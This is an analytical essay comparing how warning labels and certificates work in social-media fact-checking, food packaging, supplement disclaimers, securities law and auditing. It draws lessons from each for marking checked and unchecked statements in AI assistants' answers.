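The November 2026 midterm elections were the first nationwide US vote under Meta's new Community Notes system. Mantzarlis (2026) reports in *Meta’s election Community Notes caught politicians — but weren’t always fact checks* that notes appeared on politicians' posts, but that some of them weren't fact checks. Meta is now testing the system in 16 Latin American countries and may end professional fact-checking there too. Its Oversight Board has urged it to keep both, according to The Straits Times' *Oversight board asks Meta not to replace fact-checking with Community Notes* (2026).

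### How many false posts get a flag, and how late

Meta says that its system has more than 1.4 million contributors and has produced over 50,000 notes on Facebook, Instagram and Threads. Mündges (2026), in *Meta Brings Community Notes to LatAm Without Showing What Success Looks Like*, observes that this is very few, about one note for every 28 contributors. These figures don't show what share of false posts received a note. Mantzarlis (2026), in *Meta says Community Notes is bigger than fact-checking*, gives a closer estimate. Only 3% of the false Instagram posts that one fact-checking website had debunked had a note. That website's choice of posts may not be typical, but the result suggests that most known falsehoods on Instagram stay unmarked.

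Most notes proposed on X are never published; *The Synthetic Media Shift* (2026) cites research that puts the published share at about 11.5%. *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X* (2025), a review of the system's first four years, cites a finding that 91% of posts with a proposed note never got one that raters found helpful. Raters have the most trouble agreeing on polarising subjects such as national elections, so even accurate notes on those subjects often go unpublished. The lack of a note is therefore especially weak evidence that a political post is accurate.

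Notes also arrive late. *Beyond the Crowd* (2025) examined about 30,000 notes on health posts. The median wait was 10.4 hours for a first note and another 7.2 hours for the raters' verdict, or roughly 18 hours in all. According to the four-year review, X attaches only 13.5% of helpful notes by the time the post has had half the attention it will ever get. Professional fact-checking was no quicker at Facebook, where tags appeared more than three days after a fact-checker's verdict, according to an email leaked in 2017.

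A note's effect depends largely on how soon it appears. *The Laziness of the Crowd* (2026) cites evidence that notes cut reposts by about half if they arrive within 12 hours and do little after 47 hours. This may help explain why estimates of the overall effect vary so much. One analysis found that notes reduced the spread of misleading posts by 61%, but a later one by the same researchers found no effect on engagement. An AI assistant has an advantage here because a program can check an answer before the user sees it.

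### Can flags do harm when coverage is this low?

Pennycook and colleagues warn that flags could increase the total spread of false stories if they reach fewer than about a third of them. In their second experiment, stamping some false stories "FALSE" cut sharing of those stories by 13.7 percentage points but raised sharing of unstamped false stories by 6.4. At those rates, the total increase outweighs the total reduction when fewer than 32% of false stories are stamped.

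At the 3% coverage Mantzarlis found on Instagram, a flag as strong as that stamp would lower average sharing of false posts by 0.4 points. A spillover of just over 0.4 points on the other 97% would cancel this benefit, and the spillover in the experiment was 15 times as large.

The spillover should shrink as coverage falls, though, as Pennycook and colleagues recognise. Their participants knew that Snopes had checked three-quarters of the headlines. If half the headlines are false and the checkers make no errors, the absence of a flag raises the chance that a headline is true from 50% to 80%. At 3% coverage, the chance rises only to 50.8%, an increase about one-fortieth as large. If sharing follows belief, flags at that coverage would still do a little good among readers who know how few posts are checked, but they could do net harm among readers who think the platform checks most of them.

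Nobody yet knows which kind of reader is more common on a real platform. Pennycook, Clayton and Pawelczyk, each working with different colleagues, all marked at least half of the false or AI-made items they showed people, many times the share that volunteers mark on Instagram.

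## Food labels: warnings, seals and disclaimers

Fact-checkers reach only a small share of social media posts, but a government can require a label on nearly every food packet in a shop. Some food labels have also existed for long enough to show how manufacturers respond over decades when a label affects their sales or legal risk. Those responses largely explain why one kind of warning changed what people eat, while others became so common that shoppers learned very little from them.

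### Chile's black octagons

In June 2016, Chile began requiring black octagons on the front of packaged foods that have added sugar, sodium or saturated fat and exceed a fixed limit. Each octagon reads "high in", followed by sugars, sodium, saturated fats or calories, and a packet can carry up to four. The sugar limit for solid food started at 22.5 grams per 100 grams, then fell to 15 grams in 2018 and 10 grams in 2019. The same law restricted the marketing of these products to children and banned their sale in schools.

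Taillie, Bercholz and colleagues (2024), in *Decreases in purchases of energy, sodium, sugar, and saturated fat*, tracked the shopping of 2,844 households from 2013 to 2019 and compared it with what earlier trends predicted. In the second phase of Chile's food labeling law, people bought 36.8% less sugar than predicted in products over the final limits, a difference of about 30 calories, or two teaspoons of sugar, per person per day. They offset roughly a quarter of that drop by buying more sugar in products under the limits, so their total sugar purchases were 20.2% lower than predicted. Total calories purchased were 8.3% lower.

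Shoppers do not seem to have stopped noticing the octagons over time. The fall in sugar from products over the limits grew from 26.7% in the first phase to 36.8% in the second, although stricter limits and a daytime ban on television advertising probably helped. The exact figures depend on the prediction of what shoppers would have bought without the law, and some changed when Taillie and colleagues based that prediction on fewer months of earlier data.

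These results are for the whole law. *Equilibrium Effects of Food Labeling Policies* (Barahona, Otero and Otero, 2023) examines the octagons themselves, using sales records from Walmart, Chile's largest food retailer. Sales of breakfast cereals with an octagon fell by 26.4% relative to cereals without one. To find out what shoppers believe when there are no octagons, the researchers also asked 1,500 people in Argentina to estimate the calories in each cereal. The estimates correlated only weakly with the true figures (0.26).

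A flag changes behaviour most when it contradicts what people believe. Cereals that people had wrongly thought low in calories lost about 40% of their sales, and the loss lasted. Those that people already thought high in calories lost some sales at first but recovered within six months. Both groups were under the same advertising and school rules, so the difference probably comes from what shoppers learned from the octagons.

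Barahona, Otero and colleagues (2024), in *Single-Threshold Food Labeling Policies*, extended the analysis to other foods. Marked soft drinks lost only 10% of their sales relative to unmarked ones, and a survey showed that people already knew which drinks were sugary. Shoppers also rarely switched from one kind of food to another, so the octagons could do little in categories where virtually every product had one or virtually none did. Those categories accounted for 59% of spending.

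### What manufacturers changed

Manufacturers also responded. In *Changes in the critical nutrient content of packaged foods and beverages*, Rebolledo, Ferrer-Rosende and colleagues (2025) applied the final limits to best-selling products from every year of their study. The share exceeding at least one limit fell from 70.8% before the law to 52.5% by 2020.

How much manufacturers reformulate a product depends on how hard the change is to make. Sweeteners can replace sugar in yogurt, and makers reformulated virtually all the yogurts that had been over the limits. In biscuits, sugar also provides bulk, and only 5% changed enough to matter. Many manufacturers did no more than they had to. Of 55 cereals above the first calorie limit of 350 calories per 100 grams in 2016, 13 no longer exceeded it two years later, and eight of those were right at the limit.

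Sehgal, Ng and colleagues (2026), in *Immediate Beverage Reformulation and Sustained Consumer Behavior Change*, found that the sugar people bought in drinks fell by 35%, from 17.1 to 11.2 grams a day. In the first phase, reformulation by manufacturers and changes in what shoppers bought contributed about equally. In the second, sugar fell by a further 2 grams. Reformulation accounted for only 0.3 grams of that, and most of the rest came from people choosing different drinks or buying less.

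It is less clear whether Chileans became healthier. *The impact of Chile's multipronged food labelling and advertising law* (Paraje, Valdés and colleagues, 2026) studied 321,597 children aged four to six. With up to 18 months under the law, the estimated chance of being overweight or obese was 2.85 percentage points lower for girls and 2.40 points lower for boys. The researchers urge caution about the result for girls. They also had only one measurement from before the law for the children with the longest exposure, so they couldn't check whether excess weight was already changing differently among those children. *Institutional gatekeeping of food and beverage marketing in schools and youth sport* reports that yearly school measurements from 2013 to 2019 showed no sustained decline in excess weight. Both findings can be right if excess weight would have risen without the law.

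### Why an unmarked packet is informative in Chile

Two laboratories measuring the sugar in a cereal will nearly always agree on whether it exceeds the limit. The octagons are also compulsory, so a manufacturer cannot leave one off a product that is over the limit. In the earlier formulas, this means coverage is close to 100% and the error rates are close to zero. If coverage were exactly 100% and the error rates exactly zero, flags and certificates would give the reader the same information, because a packet with no flag must have passed.

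The labelling system has small gaps. Small producers had three extra years to comply, and the law exempted the smallest firms until June 2026. Plain oats have more than 350 calories per 100 grams but no octagon, because they contain no added sugar, sodium or fat. A cereal with no octagon may also be just under the limit, which Chilean consumers interviewed by Barahona and colleagues didn't seem to realise.

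Manufacturers also have no incentive to over-warn. A cereal maker that put an octagonal warning on a product under the limits could lose a quarter of that product's sales and the right to sell it in schools.

### "May contain nuts"

Notices such as "may contain nuts" warn of traces that get into food by accident, usually because a factory also handles nuts. In many countries, manufacturers decide whether to print them. *Precautionary labelling of foods for allergen content* cites a survey of more than 20,000 American products that found notices on 17% of all products and on more than 50% of foods such as cookies and confectionery. *Allergens labeling on French processed foods* found notices on 39% of products and 90% of cereal bars.

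Most packets with a precautionary allergen notice contain no detectable allergen. *Peanut and hazelnut occurrence as allergens in foodstuffs with precautionary allergen labeling*, a Canadian laboratory study, found peanut in 31 of 628 samples with a peanut notice, or 5%. In *Food allergen advisory labeling and product contamination with egg, milk, and peanut*, Ford and colleagues (2010) detected egg, milk or peanut in 5.3% of American products with a notice and 1.9% of similar products without one.

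Products with a notice are nearly three times as likely to have a detectable allergen, so the notice is real evidence. But someone who obeys every notice gives up about 19 clean products to avoid one contaminated one, and someone who relies on the absence of a notice will still encounter an allergen in about one product in fifty. Many marked foods contain too little allergen to cause a reaction, so detecting it doesn't show that a food is dangerous. *Recent Advances in Management of Pediatric Food Allergy* warns that some foods without a notice contain enough. It also cites a finding that shoppers who avoid marked products spend 39% more time looking for suitable food and 11% more money.

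The American survey found 25 versions of the wording, including "may contain", "produced on shared equipment" and "made in the same factory as". Without a common standard, there is no reason to think that these indicate different levels of risk, though a reader might assume they do.

### Why manufacturers over-warn

Suppose a factory sometimes makes peanut biscuits on the same line as plain ones. A recall of the plain biscuits would cost $1 million, while a "may contain peanuts" notice would cost $1,000 in lost profit because some allergic customers would stop buying them. If the notice removed the risk of a recall, it would be worth printing whenever that risk exceeded one in a thousand. A manufacturer who follows this rule will put notices on many products that would never have caused trouble. In general, if a warning costs W and failing to warn could lead to a loss of L, it pays to warn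 whenever the chance of that loss exceeds W/L.

Each manufacturer's decision is sensible, but together these decisions make precautionary allergen notices less useful to people with allergies, who have more reason to ignore them. Rules may not help much if they don't change manufacturers' incentives. In Latin America, *Characteristics of Allergen Labelling and Precautionary Allergen Labelling in Packaged Food Products* found notices on 38.2% of products in countries that regulate them, which is within the range of 19.2% to 44.7% in countries that don't.

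### Adding sesame in order to declare it

An extreme case arose in the United States when sesame became the country's ninth major food allergen on 1 January 2023. Manufacturers now had to declare it as an ingredient and keep it out of other products. Bakeries found the second duty hard because traces of sesame remain on production lines even after vigorous cleaning, according to the trade magazine Baking Business.

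According to FARE, a food-allergy charity, a company can face a costly recall over an undeclared allergen even if the packet has a "may contain" notice. Listing sesame as an ingredient removes that risk, but the list has to be true, so some manufacturers added a little sesame to bread that had never contained any and then declared it.

Robert Califf, then commissioner of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), acknowledged this in *An Update on Sesame Allergen Labeling on Food Packages* (2023). He noted that other manufacturers had set aside sesame-free factories or equipment, as the law intended. Adding sesame was also legal, but it reduced the choice of foods for people with sesame allergies.

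Bimbo Bakeries, which describes itself as the largest commercial baker in the United States, added sesame to everything baked on the same line as sesame products and called this the "most protective approach" for allergic customers, as Henderson (2024) reports in *Bimbo Bakeries Defends Practice of Intentionally Adding, Falsely Listing Sesame as Ingredient*. Its Phoenix factory used no sesame on its bread line, but the company listed sesame on four breads made there because other factories put it in breads of the same name. The FDA objected to these false declarations in a June 2024 warning letter, but it has also said that it cannot stop companies from adding sesame.

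A warning label improves a product only if fixing the fault costs the producer less than carrying the label. For many manufacturers, the cheapest response to the octagonal warning labels was to take sugar out, whereas the cheapest response to sesame labelling rules was often to add sesame so that the warning was accurate.

### Proposition 65

California voters approved Proposition 65 in 1986. It requires businesses with ten or more employees to warn people before exposing them to any of about 900 chemicals that the state lists as causes of cancer or reproductive harm. Fines can reach $2,500 a day for each violation. Private citizens and their lawyers can sue and keep part of the penalty, and the business must prove the exposure was low enough to need no warning.

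A sign can cost a small company far less than a laboratory test and a legal defence, so Californians see warnings in car parks, hotels and furniture shops. For most of the law's history, a warning did not have to name the chemical. In 2018, a Los Angeles judge ruled that coffee sellers had to warn customers about acrylamide, which forms when beans are roasted. State regulators exempted coffee the next year because the evidence did not show that drinking it raises the risk of cancer. Without the exemption, coffee would have carried the same warning as far more dangerous exposures.

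The law may still have reduced exposure, because some manufacturers would rather remove a chemical than warn about it. In *Trends in NHANES Biomonitored Exposures in California and the United States following Enactment of California's Proposition 65*, Knox and colleagues (2024) found that levels of several listed chemicals in people's bodies had fallen. They fell nationwide as well as in California, so it is hard to say how much the law contributed. Exposure to some unlisted substitutes rose. If the law helped, it was probably more because manufacturers feared lawsuits than because shoppers learned anything from the signs.

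### Smart Choices and "free from" seals

Certificates fail in a different way, by endorsing products they shouldn't. In 2009, a group of large American food companies, including Kellogg's, Kraft and PepsiCo, launched Smart Choices, a green tick for the front of healthier products. Froot Loops, a children's cereal that was about 41% sugar by weight, qualified with exactly 12 grams of sugar a serving, the programme's limit for cereals. In Chile, the same recipe would have needed an octagonal warning label even under the country's loosest sugar limit.

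Newspapers ridiculed the tick, the FDA said that it would examine such labels, and Connecticut's attorney general opened an investigation. The companies suspended the programme in October, about two months after the ticks began to appear widely. The criteria were public, and a laboratory could have checked whether a food met them. The fault was that companies selling sweet cereals had helped to decide how much sugar a cereal with the tick could contain. The FDA avoids that conflict of interest by setting its own criteria for the word "healthy" on packets.

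A missing tick was also hard to interpret. Companies had to pay up to $100,000 a year to take part, so a packet of plain oats might lack the tick only because its maker had not joined.

"Free from" seals have done better. In the Canadian study, only one of 234 samples with a peanut-free claim (0.4%) contained detectable peanut, at 0.7 parts per million. The rate for products with a "may contain" notice was about 12 times as high. The two groups probably differ in more than the label, since a company that makes a peanut-free claim has likely chosen products and factories where peanuts are easy to keep out. But shoppers can benefit from that choice without knowing how the company made it.

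Gluten-free labels allow a comparison between marked and unmarked food. An American product labelled "gluten-free" must contain less than 20 parts per million of gluten. The independent Gluten-Free Certification Organization sets a limit of 10 and requires testing and inspections. In *Gluten detection in foods available in the United States*, Sharma and colleagues (2015) found that 1.1% of 275 foods labelled gluten-free contained 20 parts per million or more, compared with 19.4% of 186 foods that had no such label and listed no wheat, barley or rye as ingredients. Not all the labelled foods were independently certified, so the result shows the value of the label in general.

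A missing gluten-free label is useful here too. For someone with coeliac disease, whose immune system reacts to gluten, a one-in-five chance that an unmarked product contains gluten is a good reason to avoid it. Most other shoppers don't need to know, and the label doesn't inconvenience them.

These seals work partly because their claims are so narrow. "Gluten-free" refers only to gluten, not to whether a biscuit is good for you, and anyone with a test kit can challenge it. The Smart Choices tick stood for a product's overall nutritional value, which left much more room for argument and for generous criteria.

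### Health claims with weak evidence

The octagons and "free from" seals concern facts that a laboratory can establish. AI assistants also make many statements based on thin evidence. The closest match on a food packet is the *qualified health claim*, a statement that a food may reduce the risk of a disease, with a disclaimer about the evidence.

The FDA normally allows a health claim only if qualified experts largely agree that the evidence supports it. In 1999, a federal appeals court held in *Pearson v. Shalala* that the agency could not ban weaker claims if a disclaimer would keep them from misleading people. The FDA then had to find words for different amounts of evidence, and in 2003 it proposed four levels.

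| Level | Evidence | Disclaimer |
|---|---|---|
| A | Experts largely agree | None |
| B | Good, but not conclusive | "the evidence is not conclusive" |
| C | Limited | "limited and not conclusive" |
| D | Very little | "little scientific evidence supporting this claim" |

FDA researchers Derby and Levy tested disclaimers of this kind on shoppers in *Effects of Strength of Science Disclaimers on the Communication Impacts of Health Claims* (2005). They found that words alone did not reliably tell people which claims had better evidence. Letter grades conveyed the order more successfully, but a claim with a "B" could seem better supported than a fully approved claim, which carried no grade. Shoppers had no way to know that an ungraded claim was at the highest level.

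*Consumer Perceptions of Graded, Graphic and Text Label Presentations for Qualified Health Claims* (Kapsak and colleagues, 2008) also found that people struggled to distinguish four levels, especially when the levels were expressed in words. People tended to read a grade as a rating of the product itself, including its quality and safety, rather than of the evidence for the claim. This mistake is easy to make because grades on food usually describe the food, as Europe's Nutri-Score does. But a very wholesome food can carry a "D" claim if nobody has studied the claim properly.

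Even a strongly worded disclaimer leaves the claim in front of the reader. In 2005, the FDA agreed to a statement about green tea and breast cancer. It says that two studies did not show a lower risk among green tea drinkers, that one weaker study suggested the tea might reduce the risk, and that the FDA considers this "highly unlikely". A packet with this statement still mentions green tea and protection from breast cancer together, and a shopper who only skims it may remember little else.

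### "Not evaluated by the Food and Drug Administration"

Dietary supplements carry a simpler disclaimer. Under a 1994 law, a manufacturer may say without FDA approval that a supplement "supports immune health", for example. The label must state that the FDA has not evaluated the claim and that the product is not meant to treat or prevent any disease.

The first part of the disclaimer on American dietary supplements is a "not checked" label, the third state in a three-state scheme. It has worked poorly, although Americans have had three decades to get used to it. *What Makes Consumers Think Dietary Supplements Are Safe and Effective?* (Dodge and Kaufman, 2007) found in an experiment that the disclaimer did not noticeably change how safe or effective people thought a supplement was. A research review by Kesselheim and colleagues (2015) has its conclusion in the title, *Mandatory Disclaimers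 on Dietary Supplements Do Not Reliably Communicate the Intended Issues*.

A "not checked" label may still work elsewhere. Most people understood it in the second experiment by Pennycook and colleagues, where they could compare unchecked headlines with ones stamped "TRUE" or "FALSE". The supplement disclaimer, by contrast, is usually in small print, and every bottle that makes such a claim has the same one, so a buyer never sees what an evaluated claim would look like. A cereal can also claim to support immune health without FDA review, but it needs no disclaimer, which may lead shoppers to think that someone has checked its claim.

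### What carries over to AI answers

Some statements by an AI assistant can be checked about as reliably as the sugar content of a cereal. A program can check whether a quotation matches its source, a sum is right or a maximum dose agrees with the drug's leaflet, and two competent checkers will rarely disagree. If the program checks every statement of this kind, the lack of a warning can be as informative as the lack of an octagon on a Chilean packet. A developer can also do what the yogurt makers did and have the assistant correct a faulty sentence before anyone sees it.

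The hypothesis that gut bacteria explain why some patients tolerate ibuprofen and lisinopril together is more like the claim about green tea, because no test kit can settle it and a checker can only describe the evidence. The studies of health claims suggest that a phrase such as "limited evidence" will not tell most readers how doubtful the hypothesis is, and that a letter grade may make it look more authoritative than an ungraded fact. Unlike a packet, an AI answer can show strong and weak statements side by side, using the same set of marks. This may help readers learn what each mark means, although the packet studies did not test it.

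Over-warning also does harm with AI answers, and an AI developer's incentives look more like the biscuit factory's than the cereal maker's. Adding "this may be inaccurate" to an answer takes no effort and drives few users away, while a confident error about a drug could end in a lawsuit. Unless the developer loses something by adding needless flags, it has good reason to put them on nearly everything, and the woman with the sore knee will learn to skip them.

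## Securities disclosure: cautionary language, auditors' assurance and liability

A listed American company's annual report contains both flags and certificates. It includes warnings that the company's forecasts may be wrong and an auditor's opinion that its accounts give a fair picture. Investors sue over both, so courts and regulators have had to decide how specific a warning must be and who is liable when an assurance is false.

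### Warnings on forecasts

Nobody can certify a forecast as true when a company makes it. American judges dealt with this through the *bespeaks caution* doctrine, under which a failed forecast is not fraud if the document containing it warned investors so specifically that a reasonable investor would not have relied on it.

The best-known example is the Taj Mahal, Donald Trump's casino in Atlantic City. Its bond prospectus stated a belief that the casino would earn enough to pay its debts, but also warned that it had no operating history to support such a forecast. The casino ran short of money within a year of opening, and bondholders sued. In 1993, a federal appeals court upheld the dismissal of their case because the warnings addressed the specific forecast in dispute. A general warning that investments are risky would ordinarily not have been enough, because the court required warnings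 that were "substantive and tailored to the specific future projections, estimates or opinions" that investors challenged.

Congress wrote a similar rule into a 1995 law, the Private Securities Litigation Reform Act. Its *safe harbour* protects companies from private lawsuits over forward-looking statements, such as forecasts and plans. A company can qualify by identifying the statement as forward-looking and adding what the U.S. Code calls "meaningful cautionary statements identifying important factors that could cause actual results to differ materially". FindLaw's *Finding the Harbor* describes an alternative test, under which a company without adequate warnings is still protected unless the investor proves that the speaker knew the forecast was false. The safe harbour excludes initial public offerings, where investors have the least history to judge by.

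Courts have disagreed about how closely a warning must match what later goes wrong. In *Harris v. Ivax* (1999), discussed in FindLaw's *Application Of The Safe Harbor For Forward-Looking Statements*, cautionary statements protected a drug company's press releases. The warnings had not mentioned the particular loss that followed, but the appeals court found that they described risks of similar importance.

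Another appeals court was stricter in *Asher v. Baxter* (2004), a case about a maker of medical products. A lawyer at the law firm Paul Weiss explains that under *Asher* investors could demand internal documents before a judge ruled on the warnings, unless the warnings had named the risk that occurred. Without those documents, a judge cannot tell whether managers warned of the dangers that worried them most. The lawyer writes that the ruling did not destroy the safe harbour, as some commentators had feared it would.

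Boilerplate failed the statutory test in *Slayton v. American Express* (2010). In May 2001, American Express predicted that losses on its high-yield bonds would be substantially lower for the rest of the year. In July, it announced a charge of $826 million. The company had warned only of a potential deterioration in the high-yield sector, and it kept the same wording after learning that its own bonds were in trouble. The appeals court found the warning too vague to be meaningful. American Express still won under the alternative test because the investors could not show that its managers knew the forecast was false.

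If an AI answer claims that three days of ibuprofen is too short a course to do harm, "AI can make mistakes" is a poor flag by the standard of these cases. "Neither leaflet gives a safe number of days" would be much better, because it identifies what is wrong with the claim.

### Do investors learn anything from risk factors?

In 2005, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American securities markets, began requiring a section on risk factors in most companies' annual reports. *The Evolution of 10-K Textual Disclosure* (Dyer, Lang and Stice-Lawrence, 2017) found that the typical annual report roughly doubled in length between 1996 and 2013, and that risk factors were one of three topics that accounted for virtually all of the growth. Over the same period, the reports became more repetitive and less specific.

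Risk-factor sections still contain useful information. In *The Benefits of Specific Risk-Factor Disclosures* (2016), Hope, Hu and Lu measured specificity by counting details such as names, places and amounts. Share prices reacted more strongly to reports with more specific risk factors, and analysts assessed those companies' risks better.

In *Lazy Prices*, Cohen, Malloy and Nguyen (2020) compared companies' reports with their earlier ones. Companies that made large changes to the wording had worse share returns over the following months than companies that repeated themselves, and changes to the risk factors were especially informative. But prices barely moved when the reports came out, so most investors seem to have missed the new warnings among the old ones.

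In 2020, the SEC tried to make risk-factor sections easier to use. It told companies to put generic risks at the end under their own heading, and to add a summary of no more than two pages if the section was longer than 15 pages. An AI assistant could similarly keep its standing disclaimer separate from flags on particular sentences. It could also highlight any flag that is new since the user last asked the same question.

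### When silence misleads

The safe harbour concerns what a company says, but in *Macquarie Infrastructure Corp. v. Moab* (2024) the Supreme Court considered what a company leaves out. Macquarie owned a business that stored fuel, including a high-sulphur oil used by ships. An international rule was about to restrict sulphur in ships' fuel, but Macquarie did not discuss it in its public filings. When Macquarie later announced that it had lost storage business, its share price fell by about 41%. Moab, an investor, sued under Rule 10b-5(b), a general ban on misleading statements, and argued that a separate SEC rule had required Macquarie to disclose the threat.

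The Court ruled unanimously that a pure omission cannot support such a claim. Cleary Gottlieb's *Supreme Court Rejects Private Cause of Action for "Pure Omissions"* quotes the Court's definition of a pure omission as silence in circumstances that don't give it "any particular meaning". Half-truths remain actionable. *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab* (Baker and Dikkers, 2024) quotes the Court's description of them as statements that are true as far as they go but leave out "critical qualifying information". In the Court's example, a child who doesn't tell his parents that he ate a whole cake makes a pure omission, while one who tells them only that he had dessert tells a half-truth.

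Macquarie's silence could still have had consequences under other provisions. The SEC can enforce its own disclosure rules. Faegre Drinker's *Supreme Court Decides Macquarie Infrastructure Corp. v. Moab Partners, L.P.* also notes that the Court drew a contrast with Section 11(a) of the Securities Act of 1933. That section lets investors sue when a registration statement, the document for selling new securities to the public, omits a fact that the law requires.

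The distinction between pure omissions and half-truths is useful for AI answers, although the ruling governs only securities. If a developer uses no marks, the unmarked sentence about paracetamol is like a pure omission. If the developer announces "we flag doubtful statements", a missing flag suggests that the sentence was checked and not found doubtful. The announcement is then close to a half-truth for any sentence the checker never examined, which a "not checked" label would correct.

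A warning can mislead if it presents a known problem as only a possibility. Facebook told investors that outsiders might misuse its users' data, when it already knew that the consultancy Cambridge Analytica had done so. In 2023, an appeals court let investors sue over this, and the Supreme Court later took up Facebook's appeal but dismissed it without a decision. An AI assistant would make the same mistake if it wrote "this dose may be out of date" when its checker had already found the new dose.

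### Audits, reviews and unchecked accounts

Accountants offer several levels of assurance on accounts, each with its own procedures and wording, which makes their vocabulary the most exact model available for AI certificates.

| Service | What the accountant does | What the accountant reports | A similar mark on an AI answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audit | Tests transactions, confirms balances with outsiders, inspects stock | The accounts are fair in all material respects | "The leaflet supports this" |
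| Review | Questions managers and looks for figures that seem out of line | "Not aware of any material modifications" that the accounts need | "We searched the leaflets and found no contradiction" |
| Compilation | Arranges the managers' figures into accounts | No assurance | "Not checked" |

An audit gives *reasonable assurance*, which is high but not absolute. Auditors test samples and ignore errors too small to affect an investor's decisions. They don't certify that the company's forecasts will come true or that its shares are worth buying.

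A review gives *negative assurance*, meaning that the accountant found no sign of a serious problem but did not look hard enough to rule one out. It is cheaper than an audit because the accountant normally skips the testing and the letters to banks and customers. A small private company might pay two or three times as much for an audit. American rules require listed companies to have their annual accounts audited but their quarterly accounts only reviewed.

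Negative assurance would suit many AI statements, but it can easily mislead. The leaflets don't compare the two painkillers, so a program that checked the sentence about paracetamol against them could truthfully report "no contradiction found". The woman with the sore knee would probably take this as support, so the mark should also show whether the sources discuss the question.

An auditor who cannot give a clean opinion issues one of three others. A *qualified opinion* certifies the accounts except for a stated problem. An *adverse opinion* means that the accounts as a whole are materially wrong. A *disclaimer of opinion* means that the auditor could not obtain enough evidence to judge. An AI checker that separated adverse opinions from disclaimers would avoid confusing "false" with "unsupported", and it could give a qualified certificate to a sentence that is right except for its date.

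### When the certified party pays

Precise wording does not help if the checker has a reason to be lenient. Credit-rating agencies such as Moody's certify how likely a bond is to pay what it promises, and the bond's seller usually chooses and pays the agency. In 2006, Moody's gave its highest rating, AAA, to about 30 mortgage-related securities every working day. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress set up to investigate the 2008 crisis, reported in 2011 that 83% of the mortgage securities rated AAA in 2006 were eventually downgraded.

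A downgraded security does not necessarily default. In *Mortgage-Backed Securities and the Financial Crisis of 2008* (2018), Ospina and Uhlig found that home-mortgage securities issued with AAA ratings up to 2008 had lost an average of only 2.3% by the end of 2013. But an AAA rating is supposed to mean that investors need not reconsider a bond's safety, and most of the AAA ratings given to these securities in 2006 did not last.

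*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) cites two studies suggesting that money influenced the agencies' ratings, though an honest mistake about house prices may also have contributed. Griffin and Tang found that, within a single agency, the team monitoring existing ratings judged collateralised debt obligations (securities built from pools of other debts) more accurately than the team closer to the business side. The gap between the two teams' judgements predicted later downgrades. Strobl and Xia compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. The ratings differed more when the agency paid by companies probably had more business at stake.

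### The Gujarat audit experiment

Duflo's team directly tested what happens when auditors no longer depend on the companies they check. In the Indian state of Gujarat, heavily polluting factories must hire a private auditor to measure their emissions and report to the regulator. The factories paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit. Most were textile plants, where proper measurements cost roughly 40,000 rupees, so some auditors probably skipped some measurements.

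The experiment covered 473 factories over two years. About half kept the existing system. For the others, Duflo and colleagues changed four things:

- they assigned each factory an auditor at random;
- they paid auditors a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund;
- they sent independent engineers to repeat 20% of the readings, without telling auditors which ones;
- in the second year, they paid the most accurate half of the auditors 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

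The engineers also made unannounced back-checks at factories that had kept the old system. For suspended particles from boiler chimneys, auditors reported that only 7% of these factories exceeded the legal limit, but the engineers found that 59% did. Auditors put 73% of their readings just under the limit, in the top quarter of the permitted range, probably because readings near the limit looked more believable than very low ones. Of the engineers' readings, 19% fell in that range.

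The next table covers all the pollutants and is calculated from the estimates by Duflo and colleagues.

| Share of readings within the limit | Old system | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| According to back-checks | 56% | 62% |
| According to auditors | 85% | 67% |
| Excess in auditors' reports | 29 points | 5 points |

The reforms cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. If auditors rarely reported a clean factory as dirty, the chance that a certified reading was within the limit rose from about 66% under the old system to about 92% under the new one. Auditors who worked under both systems at once reported more truthfully under the new one, so replacing bad auditors with good ones does not fully explain the improvement.

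Factories also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average. The dirtiest ones improved most, presumably because they expected the regulator to learn of their emissions and punish them.

Most of the reforms started together, so the experiment cannot show how much each contributed. Duflo and colleagues argue that the reforms depend on one another. Without back-checks, auditors could take the higher fees without doing better audits, and back-checks alone would do little if factories could still choose lenient auditors.

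An AI developer that chooses and pays its own checker is like a factory under the old system. An industry fund could instead pay checkers and assign them at random, and a second team could secretly repeat some of their checks. Repeat checks should be cheaper for AI answers than for chimneys, since a developer can send the same sentence to two checkers at almost no extra cost if both are programs.

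### Why firms prefer warnings to assurances

A warning makes its author harder to sue, but anyone who gives assurance takes on liability to the readers who rely on it. Under Section 11 of the Securities Act, investors can sue an auditor over false accounts in a registration statement, and the auditor must then show that it investigated reasonably to avoid liability. An SEC rule exempts accountants' reviews of quarterly figures, which give weaker assurance than an audit. The lower legal risk probably helps keep this weaker assurance available.

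In July 2010, the Dodd-Frank Act suddenly exposed credit rating agencies to liability under Section 11 by removing an exemption that had protected them. The agencies were still willing to sell ratings, but to avoid this liability they refused to let issuers include them in registration statements. SEC rules required ratings there for many securities backed by loans, so public sales of new loan-backed securities stalled until the SEC agreed, within days, that issuers could leave the ratings out.

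AI developers face similar incentives. Suppose 2.3% of certified statements are false, as in the earlier worked example, and one false certificate in a thousand leads to a claim for $100,000. The expected cost is $2.30 per certified statement, far more than a developer is likely to earn from it. A disclaimer costs almost nothing. Without some other pressure, we should expect developers to supply too many flags and too few certificates, much as food companies over-warn about allergens.

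One partial remedy, based on the safe harbour, is to protect developers only when a flag gives the specific reason for doubt. Another, suggested by the accountants' exemption, is to attach less liability to a mark that certifies less. A developer might accept liability for a "quoted accurately" mark even if it would never do so for a "true" mark.

### Chatbot disclaimers in court

Courts have only begun to decide how much protection an AI disclaimer gives. In *Walters v. OpenAI*, a journalist named Riehl asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit, and it falsely stated that the radio host Mark Walters was accused of embezzlement. Walters sued OpenAI for defamation. A Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in May 2025, citing ChatGPT's disclaimers and Riehl's admission that he had not believed the output, according to Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI, L.L.C.* (2025).

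AEI, an American think tank, notes that in addition to the standing disclaimer, ChatGPT told Riehl that it could not open the link he supplied and had no information about the period when the lawsuit was filed. These warnings were much closer than the disclaimer to the tailored caution that securities law rewards.

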